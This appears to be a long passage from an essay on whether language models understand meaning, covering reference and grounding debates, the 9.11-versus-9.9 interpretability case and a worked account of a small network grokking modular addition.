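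In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this problem to language models with a story about an octopus that intercepts messages between two people on land. It learns to use their words correctly but has never seen anything the words refer to. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) explain in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that the octopus couldn't use its skill with the word "coconut" to work out which object was a coconut. Knowing which words usually appear near "coconut" wouldn't help, because it doesn't know what those words refer to either. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

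Their conclusion is narrower than Searle's because it concerns only what a system can learn from text alone, while he rules out understanding in any computer that merely runs a program, however it was trained. Researchers disagree about their conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

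### Words that already refer

One reply to Bender and Koller is that the words in the training text already refer to things, because the people who wrote it were in contact with the world. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) develops this reply by comparing two cases. In the first, ants happen to trace a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. He knows of the mathematician Peano only from one short article, which made the same mistake of crediting Peano with Gödel's proof.

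Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. But Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him fits Gödel better. Mandelkern and Linzen, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, conclude that Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history. Luke got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they rely on experts to know the difference.

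A language model's words have a history too, and so do the octopus's, since the people who sent the messages had seen coconuts. But Luke also belongs to the community that uses the name, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes Kripke's condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this can't require explicit thoughts about reference, because children use names successfully without them. They don't claim to know whether models have even an implicit intention to do this.

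They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. They expect most people to accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. If so, reference doesn't require sensory contact. But Izzy is human, so someone who thinks that intentions require consciousness can accept this and still deny that a language model refers to anything.

Referring to something also requires much less than understanding it. Luke can refer to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him, and Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's words may refer. Their argument gives a reason to think the octopus's word "coconut" is about coconuts, but the octopus still can't pick one out.

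Some people might still say that understanding requires the right history. Chen and colleagues describe an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, through their conversations. Another person, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state, but it has never met her. If the system understands Alex and not Alex B., two systems could work identically but differ in what they understand. Neither testing the systems nor inspecting their networks would reveal the difference, though a record of their conversations would.

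### Meaning as relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill deny that reference determines meaning. People understand "justice" although they can't point to it, and "perpetual motion machine" although there can't be one. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. It is a stamp, roughly, because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery. A model can learn about these relations from text because people who had the concepts wrote the text.

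Piantadosi and Hill cite research in which a model trained only on text recovered important parts of how colours relate to one another. In other research, models needed only a few examples to match their concepts to the real things. This suggests that the models had already learned many of the right relations from text but lacked a link between those relations and the world.

Putnam showed why the link matters by imagining a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid that people drink and swim in looks like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have connected the word "water" with rain, thirst and washing in the same ways. Yet each group's word would have referred to the liquid on its own planet. So relations between concepts do not by themselves determine what a word is about.

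Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they agree that the octopus is missing something, such as what a coconut looks like. Their view also fits well with Mandelkern and Linzen's. The history of the word "water" can determine which liquid it refers to, while the concept's relations to other concepts give a model something to understand about that liquid. Piantadosi and Hill say researchers have to examine a model's internal states to find out whether it has the right relations, because neither its training data nor its design is enough to show this. This part of their position supports the internal-model account.

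### Models that see and act

Bender and Koller's octopus describes language models less accurately than it did in 2020, because many models now process images as well as text. An octopus that had seen labelled photographs of coconuts could pick one out. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports that models do learn such links between words and things. Models gave a word a higher probability when the matching thing was present in the environment described to them, and simple statistics about which items appear together could not fully explain the effect. But *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) cautions that researchers had not yet shown that such links give models more robust representations of meaning or better reasoning.

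Models that act can also observe the effects of their actions. Chen and colleagues point out that for understanding a virtual world, the relevant contact is with that world, not the one outside. The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 exist only as software. GPT-6 Astra made moves in them and received the results, so its contact with them was not obviously worse than a human player's. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system needs some connection between its symbols and what they mean, but doesn't need a body. Even expert mathematicians have never seen or touched a prime number, so lack of physical contact is a weak reason to deny that a machine understands a theorem.

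A camera would not satisfy Searle, though, because it only gives the person in the room more symbols. If the robot can recognise hamburgers, pick them up and talk about them, it is hard to see what contact with them it still lacks, but it may lack the experience of seeing or tasting one.

### Grief, love and the size of the Sun

In his later work, Searle identified thought with consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his 1980 Chinese Room argument doesn't directly support this claim. Still, Chen and colleagues suggest that a Chinese speaker probably has a different experience from the person in the room, and that this difference may be part of why we say only the speaker understands.

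The claim that understanding requires experience is most plausible for love and grief. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Turner, who describes a mother telling her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't had the experiences that understanding love involves. Likewise, to understand someone who is grieving, we plausibly have to put ourselves in their place, which may require knowing what grief feels like.

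Imagining scale is a less emotional case. Someone who knows that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth seems to understand the difference much better, or perhaps differently, after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Some philosophers think this understanding requires consciously seeing or imagining something.

Chen and colleagues reply to such cases that experience may *cause* understanding without being part of it. Perhaps nobody can form an accurate internal model of love without having been in love, but the understanding could still consist in the model that the experience leaves behind. This would explain how a widow can understand a friend's grief on a day when she feels none herself. It would also allow that a machine might acquire the same model by other means, such as training on thousands of people's accounts of grief. Defenders of the experience requirement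 can answer that the widow understands because she can still remember or imagine what grief felt like, and that a machine without experience could do neither.

The reply is more convincing in the Sun example. A program with no experience could calculate that if the Sun were a bowling ball, the Earth would be about 2 millimetres across and 23 metres away. It could also answer any other question about their proportions. Seeing the peppercorn may help people mainly because large numbers are hard for them to think about, and a machine may not have that difficulty.

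Grief is a harder case because understanding it includes knowing how it feels. A system without experience might understand what causes grief, how long it tends to last and how it changes people's behaviour, but it would still not know what grief feels like. Understanding theorems or falling objects doesn't involve knowing a feeling, so there is much less reason to require experience for it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that understanding language doesn't require consciousness.

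The feeling of understanding something can be wrong, as it was for the people who overrated their knowledge of zippers. People sometimes use this to argue that understanding doesn't require any conscious experience. But that feeling is different from the experience of grief, which could still be necessary for understanding a grieving person.

### Why an experience requirement is hard to apply

If understanding requires experience, a test can't settle whether a machine understands, because a machine without experience might give the same answers as one with it. Searle makes a similar point against people who say we judge each other only by behaviour. He says he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out whether they do.

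Inspecting a language model's computation would not settle whether it has conscious experience. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until someone could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. Similarly, someone who had traced every computation in the model could explain how it came to write a sentence about grief and still not know whether it felt anything.

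A theory that linked computation to experience would change this. Functionalists, for example, hold that a state is mental because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. If they are right about experience and can say which causal roles produce it, researchers could look for those roles in a network. If Searle is right, researchers would have to study the computer's physical properties instead, because the same program could run on water pipes. Chen and colleagues report that no account of experience, or of how to measure it, is widely accepted. Two researchers could therefore know everything about a network's computations and still disagree about whether it understands.

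We attribute experience to other people and to animals without such a theory. Searle thinks we attribute it to dogs and apes because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of similar stuff to us. A computer is made of different stuff, and he thinks that once we know a program accounts for its behaviour, the behaviour is no longer a reason to attribute a mind to it. Functionalists would disagree, because they think the program might be what gives the computer a mind.

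If all understanding requires conscious experience, nobody can currently determine whether a machine understands anything. That would include a theorem the machine had proved, even if mathematicians had checked the proof and the machine could answer every question about it. Requiring experience only for understanding things like grief avoids this result. The requirement would still matter for an AI therapist, because people value expressions of empathy less once they know a machine produced them. A clinic could not test whether the therapist knows what a patient's grief is like, though it could test how well the therapist predicts what will help the patient.

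People can understand a machine's computations without knowing whether it has conscious experience. For example, engineers can find out how a network adds two numbers or retrieves the name of France's capital, and test their explanation by intervening on the network.

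## The demand to know how an AI carries out basic cognitive operations

On one strict view, people understand an AI only when they can say how it carries out basic cognitive operations, both before and after it solves nontrivial problems. These operations are simple steps of thought, such as adding or comparing two numbers, recalling the name of a capital, or looking one move ahead in a game. No single writer seems to have put the demand in these words. It is an interpretation of several texts, each of which supports part of it.

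Without such a standard, people can easily claim to understand AI. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President that recent advances had "resolved" the black box problem. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to their book on the dangers of AI, describes how researchers reacted. Neel Nanda, who worked on the Othello network and runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. When pressed, a partner at the firm later acknowledged that the claim wasn't true.

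### Two readings of "before and after"

"Before and after" can mean before and after an AI solves a particular problem. In that sense, someone who meets the demand can say in advance how a chess program will choose its next move, and can explain the choice once the program has made it. They might predict, for example, that the program will try each legal move, consider the replies and add up the value of the remaining pieces. It would be too much to ask them to predict the move itself, because anyone who could always do that would play as well as the program. Under that requirement, nobody could understand a program that plays better than they do.

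Prediction matters because explanations are easy to invent after the event. A commentator can find a reason for almost any chess move, and that reason may have nothing to do with how the program chose it. A description given in advance can be shown to be wrong. For example, a description of the program as looking only three moves ahead needs correcting if the program reliably finds wins that take five.

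"Before and after" can also mean before and after a network acquires an ability. Researchers would study the network while it still fails at a task and again once it succeeds, as some have done with a small network that learned modular addition. A stricter version would require them to know before training starts which methods the network will learn, which nobody can do for a large language model.

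The demand could be for an account of the method a finished network uses or of why training produced that method, and a person can have the first without the second. Someone who traces the method can predict how the network will handle the next problem, which may be enough for a person who only uses it. A company deciding whether to train a larger network would also want to know what training is likely to produce.

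### Artificial addition

Yudkowsky once argued that people who don't understand an ability will fail to build it into a machine. His parable *Artificial Addition* (2007) describes a world where people add by instinct, without knowing how. Experts have typed a table of sums into their calculators for numbers up to one hundred. A calculator reports an error for two hundred plus two hundred, and many philosophers conclude that calculators only simulate addition.

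The experts in the parable have many ideas for improving the calculators, but none of them tries to find out what addition is. They suggest storing more sums, letting the machine learn from sets of apples, having it read the web, evolving it, or waiting until computers are as powerful as brains. One expert recommends neural networks because "you can train them to do things without knowing how they do them".

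A real processor can add large numbers because it stores each one as an ordered row of bits and applies the same rule for adding and carrying at every position. An engineer who knows this can build an adder from scratch and predict how it will handle numbers it has never received. Yudkowsky concludes that people who lack the basic insight should look for it, because clever ways around their ignorance will fail.

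This has turned out badly as a prediction about AI. *The world where LLMs are possible*, a reply from 2023, praises the essay but points out that language models now exist. Developers made them by roughly the methods that Yudkowsky mocked, training neural networks on text from the web without knowing how the results would work. Models made this way have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

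So people can build an ability without understanding it. If the people in the parable trained a network to add, they would have a working calculator and still not know what addition is. A reader of the original essay objected that shooting at a target blindfolded is at least more likely to hit it than not shooting. Another replied that general AI is like the apple on the head of William Tell's son, where a near miss could be very unfortunate. That reply holds up better than the parable because it applies even if blind methods produce capable machines.

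### Insight and alignment

Arbital's *Effability principle* is a similar argument for understanding on grounds of safety. Arbital was an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what its designers intend. The principle is that people are more likely to align an AI the more insight they have into "the deep structure of an AI's cognitive operations". A broader understandability principle applies to any understanding of what happens inside an AI, and few people who care about alignment would dispute that broader principle.

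The main example is expected utility, a way to score actions that separates what an agent wants from what it believes. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to outcome *o* if it takes the action, U(*o*) is how much it values that outcome, and the sum covers all the outcomes. Suppose a robot mouse values getting some cheese at 10 and getting none at 0. It gives a jump an 80% chance of reaching the cheese and a climb a 50% chance. The jump scores 8 and the climb scores 5, so it jumps. It falls short and lowers its estimate for jumping to 10%. Jumping now scores 1, so it climbs. Its behaviour has changed, but it values the cheese exactly as much as before.

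An AI could keep a fixed goal, such as winning at chess, while its beliefs about which moves lead to wins keep improving. Designers can see this if they distinguish wants from beliefs. Someone who had never made that distinction might think that an AI must be free to change its goals in order to adapt to the world, and that giving it fixed goals is therefore foolish.

Researchers can gain this kind of insight before anyone builds the system, so Arbital recommends looking for it early. Such ideas often depend on one another, so adding more researchers may not produce them faster. But the principle is only that more insight helps, which is weaker than the full demand. Although Arbital advises against trying it, the article describes how someone might succeed without knowing where a large trained system's preferences are located, by monitoring the system obsessively and attempting very little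 with it.

The main opposing view is the supervisability principle. Its supporters argue that trainers can directly compare an AI's behaviour with human behaviour, which they already trust, but have no similar standard for its internal parts, so trainers should concentrate on making the behaviour match as closely as possible. The two sides disagree mainly about untested situations, where two systems that passed the same checks for different reasons may behave differently.

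### Every number in Deep Blue

Yudkowsky and Soares set a much higher standard for understanding a machine, based on Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They say that its engineers, who had put each number in the program for a purpose, could have said exactly what every number meant, including those it generated while running. The engineers could also have predicted, with some confidence, how changing a number would change the program's behaviour.

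This standard requires more than knowing that a number has something to do with a concept. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such knowledge to a biochemist's belief that a certain protein may be involved in Parkinson's disease. They estimate that interpretability research has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, though they say they did not calculate this figure.

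An engineer can meet this standard without being able to foresee a program's best moves or explain why its numbers work well. Deep Blue's engineers met it because they knew how the program carried out its basic operations, such as generating a legal move or scoring a position. They knew what every number meant, but they couldn't foresee the program's best moves because they couldn't play chess like Kasparov. An engineer might also know that a number is the bonus for a well-placed rook without knowing why that bonus wins more games than a slightly larger one.

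The standard may be stricter than necessary. An explanation of how a network compares two numbers can be correct even if it leaves thousands of the network's other activations unexplained. It needs to cover only the activations that affect the comparison, though covering all of those is already difficult, as one well-known mistake shows.

### Why a model ranked 9.11 above 9.9

In 2024 people noticed that language models often ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. The research lab Transluce investigated the mistake in a fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the lab had trained another model to write a short description of every neuron in Llama, summarising the kinds of text that activated it most strongly.

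The Transluce researchers asked Llama whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger and looked up descriptions of the neurons that were most active, especially on the word "bigger". According to the descriptions, some of them responded to the 9/11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. 9.11 comes after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed these neurons, Llama gave the right answer.

Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration because he had never seen anyone correct a language model's mistake by finding an influence inside its computation and removing it. But he points out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. He also says that knowing roughly what millions of neurons relate to is different from knowing everything about what one of them means.

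*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) instead attributes the mistake to the way models divide text into pieces. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". If it compares the last pieces, it will conclude that 9.11 is larger because 11 is greater than 9.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied a version of the mistake in the same Llama model, using 9.8 instead of 9.9. Llama answered wrongly when the prompt marked out a question and an answer, but correctly when the layout was plainer. Sandoval recorded what the attention mechanism computed in the tenth layer with the plain layout and inserted it into a run with the other layout. This corrected the answer, and the reverse swap caused the mistake. Both swaps worked 1,000 times out of 1,000, but the repeats add little evidence because Sandoval used a setting at which a model normally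 gives the same answer to the same prompt every time.

Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers, and the results are awkward for both of the simpler explanations.

| Pair | Answer if Llama compares the pieces after the point | Answer if Llama reads dates or verses | Llama's answer in the question-and-answer layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
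| 3.4 and 3.25 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Wrong | 7.85 is not a date | Right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Neither explanation predicts which pairs Llama gets wrong. Sandoval's repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11, and the paper is inconsistent about how much of the tenth layer's attention mechanism the repair needs. Perhaps 9.11 is a special case because so many texts mention the September 11 attacks. More likely, several mechanisms influence the answer and their relative strength varies from pair to pair, as we would expect from the "motley mix" that Beckmann and Queloz describe.

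*LLMs Know More about Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) gives some evidence that a model may contain the information it needs for the right answer and still give the wrong one. In several models, simple probes on the activations identified the larger of two numbers much more accurately than the models' stated answers did. The stated answers generally got worse for large or long numbers, while the probes stayed accurate.

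The Transluce demonstration is good evidence that neurons linked to dates and verses contributed to the mistake. It doesn't explain how Llama compares two decimals when it gets the answer right. Someone who could explain that could fill in the last column of the table before running the model.

### Gears and atoms

Part of the disagreement about the 9.11 mistake may arise because people want different kinds of explanation. The neuroscientist David Marr, in work with Tomaso Poggio, distinguished three levels at which someone can understand a system that processes information. For a machine that compares decimals, they are:

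- the computational level, which concerns the problem the machine solves, here finding the larger of two numbers;
- the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps it takes, such as padding 9.9 to 9.90 and comparing the digits from left to right;
- the implementation level, which concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

An explanation can be true and still be at the wrong level. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a car's differential, which lets the two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds when the car rounds a corner. Someone who asks how it works wants to know how the gears fit together. An account of quantum fields won't help them, even though the differential obeys the laws of physics. A complete list of a network's weights is unhelpful for much the same reason.

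The demand mainly concerns the algorithmic level, since different algorithms could produce the same score on a test of decimals. But naming an algorithm isn't enough, because the claim that Llama pads numbers with zeros could be false. To test it, researchers would have to find the padded digits in the activations and intervene on them, as others did with the Othello board. The demand therefore includes enough of the implementation level to connect each step to parts of the network. It doesn't extend to the transistors, since the same network would make the same comparison on a different chip.

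Most systems have more than three levels. A processor's adder is part of the machinery that runs a program, but it also has its own algorithm, made of simpler steps on single bits. People who ask how a network "works" therefore need to say which operation they mean and how far down the explanation has to go.

### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

Even complete access to a machine may not reveal its algorithm. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understood. The chip was the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had dissolved its casing, photographed the silicon, worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected and built a simulator from the results. Jonas and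 Kording used the simulator to record every transistor and wire while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

They first removed one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study an animal with a small brain injury. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. These transistors help with simple functions such as addition, which that game happened to need in a way the others didn't. From the removals alone, a researcher might have wrongly concluded that a transistor was specialised for Donkey Kong.

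Next, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switching like the firing of a nerve cell and compared it with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors switched much more often at certain brightnesses. None of the five transistors they examined was directly related to the pixel's brightness, though a researcher who saw the same pattern in a brain might have concluded that the cells represent brightness.

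Some methods did better. A statistical method for finding the main patterns in the activity of all the transistors picked out the chip's clock signal and the signal for reading from or writing to memory. Another method, which tests whether activity in one area helps predict later activity in another, correctly found that the instruction decoder affects the status bits. But it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the other registers in Pitfall.

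None of the methods revealed what electrical engineering students learn about such a chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. If the instruction is to add two stored numbers, the chip sends them to a unit that contains an adder for whole bytes. This adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates of a few transistors each. The simulator produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, so lack of data was not the problem.

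Jonas and Kording could tell that the methods had failed because they already knew the right answer. Researchers who study language models use similar methods but usually have no known answer to check against. The Transluce researchers, for example, noted which neurons were active and then switched some off. Their description of a "Bible verse neuron" could mislead in the same way as a description of a Donkey Kong transistor if the neuron does something more general that Bible verses happen to require.

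The comparison with neural networks has limits. The chip was only starting the games, and Jonas and Kording say they used the methods naively. They think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. This supports the demand's focus on basic operations. Starting Donkey Kong involves many operations at once, so removing one transistor shows little about what that transistor does. If a network only has to compare two decimals, the effect of removing a part is easier to interpret.

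### Everything the best Go program knows

A more ambitious standard is for people to know everything that a machine knows. Daniel Filan (2021) proposed this in *Challenge* for the best available program that plays the board game Go. Someone who met the standard could say, without running the program, how it would respond to an opponent who copied all its moves. They could also write a new program that played the same way, without copying the numbers from the old one. They would have to keep meeting the standard as better programs appeared.

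The main objection was that "know" is too vague for this purpose. In some senses of the word, the task looks impossible. A great athlete knows how to run and throw, but nobody expects to turn those instincts into a list of statements. A program could also start out knowing almost nothing about Go, train itself for a million years and then make its first move. It is unclear whether that program knows how to play before it trains.

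Filan replied that the statements could be as plain as "it's a good idea to do *x* in case *y*", and accepted that the project might take a massive effort. But part of a Go program's skill might come from adding up 20,000 features of the board, each with its own weight. There may be no shorter description of those weights, and no reason for them except that they help the program win. Someone who learned them all would have learned everything in that part of the program, but it isn't obvious that they would understand Go any better.

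The demand to know how an AI carries out basic operations avoids much of this problem. To explain how a language model recalls capitals, researchers need to find out how it gets from a country's name to a city's name, but they don't need to list every capital it can recall. The demand is also less vulnerable to Lillicrap and Kording's argument that a network's knowledge may have no short description. The method for looking up a fact about balloons is simple, even if the facts themselves can't be compressed.

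Explaining how a network carries out a basic operation only helps if the network has a reasonably general method for it. If it recalled the capital of France one way and the capital of Peru another, an explanation of how it recalls capitals would grow with the number of countries. Llama's uneven results with decimals suggest that this is a serious possibility even for a very simple operation.

### Understanding the training instead

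Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a search for readable methods inside large networks will succeed. They cite attempts to shrink networks that recognise objects in photographs. Researchers could not readily reduce these networks to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could read the smaller networks either. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a useful description of how networks work would let programmers write a powerful one without training it.

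They recommend studying how a network learns. Someone who knows the training data, the goal of training and the rule for changing the weights can make new networks for other tasks, while someone with only the finished weights can do little except run the network on the task it already performs. They likewise advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain "learns to work" instead of how it works.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want to turn this kind of understanding into a mathematical science called learning mechanics. It starts from the rule that changes the weights during training, which in its simplest form is

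θ(*t* + 1) = θ(*t*) − η∇L(θ(*t*)).

Here θ(*t*) stands for all the weights after *t* steps, and L measures the network's error. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the rule moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate η sets how far they move.

The theory already has practical uses. If the learning rate η is too small, training takes too long, and if it is too large, training can become unstable. The best value used to change as engineers added neurons to each layer. Theorists worked out how to adjust the settings so that it stays nearly constant. Engineers can now find the best value on a small network, which takes less compute to train, and use it for a large one.

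Simon and colleagues say that people discovered today's training methods largely by trial and error, and that nobody has a unified account of why the methods work so well. They are less confident than Lillicrap and Kording that people already understand training. Both views can be right, since a programmer may know what every line of the training code does without knowing why it produces a network that can write a sonnet. The complete training rule is therefore a little like the complete list of weights, in that someone can have it and still lack an explanation.

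The two papers also differ over who has to do the understanding. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a future AI might understand a network that no human could. Simon and colleagues consider a similar suggestion and reply that people need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems, unless they trust the systems to police themselves.

Simon and colleagues propose learning mechanics as an addition to looking inside networks, not a replacement for it. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and place the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals, which they call its psychology, above both. These three roughly match Marr's levels, with learning mechanics closest to the implementation. Simon and colleagues hope learning mechanics will eventually explain why particular mechanisms form during training, which would help people meet the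 stricter demand to know what a network will learn before it learns it. But they accept that learning mechanics alone is too low-level to answer questions about meaning. People might be able to use a formula to predict exactly how fast Llama's errors fall during training, but not to tell whether Llama treats 9.11 as a number or a date.

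## A worked example: how a small network learned modular addition

Researchers have met much of the demand for understanding in one small case, modular addition. To do it, you add two numbers, divide by a fixed number and keep the remainder. On a clock, the fixed number is 12, so nine hours after 8 o'clock is 5 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

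The researchers trained a tiny transformer, with one layer and 512 neurons, to complete inputs such as "100 50 =". Each number reached the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 51 comes after 50. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others, as if it had stored a table of answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. The network's answers at first resembled those of LOOK-UP, the imaginary program with a table of falls, and later resembled those of EQUATION.

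The networks made the jump only when trained with weight decay or a similar pressure. Weight decay is a training setting that keeps shrinking all the weights, so only those that help reduce the error stay large. With enough training pairs, there was no delay, and the errors on old and new pairs fell together.

### Adding by turning round a circle

The trained network treats numbers as positions on a circle. Beckmann and Queloz explain that this makes modular addition easy, because adding two numbers becomes adding two angles, and a full turn leads back to the start. On Nanda and colleagues' account, the algorithm has four steps:

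1. Convert the inputs *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the frequency *k* is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. Combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score
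   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*),
   which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. Repeat this for several frequencies, add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

For example, this method can add 10 and 5 on an ordinary clock. With *k* = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The cosine and sine of 300 degrees are 0.5 and −0.866, and those of 150 degrees are −0.866 and 0.5. The first identity gives the cosine of the sum, (0.5 × −0.866) − (−0.866 × 0.5) = 0, and the second gives its sine, (−0.866 × −0.866) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1. The angle with these values is 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.

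The answer 3 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours, 2 and 4, score almost as high, at 0.87. Adding a second frequency, *k* = 5, makes each hour 150 degrees, which puts neighbouring numbers far apart.

| Possible answer | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 or 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
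| 7 or 11 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The waves all peak at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. This cancellation matters more with 113 numbers, because with *k* = 1 alone the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

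### Evidence from weights and interventions

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by applying the Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, to the network's weights and activations. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to a significant degree in the weights that first process the inputs, and the rest of the network used five of those. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained most of the variation in the activation. The five-wave formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores for every possible answer to every pair of inputs.

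They then removed frequencies from the scores to see how the error changed. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the error, while removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When they replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the numbers their formulas gave, the network's accuracy did not change.

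That last intervention is a much stricter test than switching neurons off, which is what the Transluce researchers did with Llama's "Bible verse" neurons. A description such as "responds to Bible verses" doesn't specify what number the neuron should produce, so nobody could replace the neuron with it.

### Watching the algorithm form

Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could check how far the algorithm had developed in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They kept only these frequencies in the scores and measured the error, which falls as the circular algorithm improves. They also removed these frequencies and measured the error on the training pairs, which rises as the network comes to depend more on the algorithm and less on memory.

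| Phase | Passes through the training pairs | Error with only the five frequencies | Training error without them | Error on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network had therefore built the circuit for modular addition well before its test results improved. During cleanup, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. Someone who had tested only the network's answers would have concluded that nothing was happening for 8,000 passes and that the ability then appeared almost at once.

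This example shows how researchers can describe an ability before, during and after a network acquires it, but they worked out the "before" part last. As Barez and colleagues point out, researchers typically derive measures of progress from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nobody could have tracked frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 during the original training run, because nobody yet knew they would matter. Nanda and colleagues also say they had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

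### Predicting what a network will learn

Later work has gone some way towards real prediction. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why each neuron settles on one frequency. A neuron's random starting weights contain a mixture of all the frequencies, which then compete. The winner is usually one that starts out strong and whose waves in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are already nearly aligned. Once the alignment is good, that frequency grows much faster than the others. Someone inspecting the starting weights could therefore often predict which frequency a neuron would end up with.

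They proved this for a simplified network with small starting weights and neurons that square their inputs. They also assumed that the network trains on every possible pair, so it has no new pairs to generalise to. Their account of grokking relies more on experiments, in which the network at first got unseen pairs right only if it had trained on the same two numbers in the opposite order.

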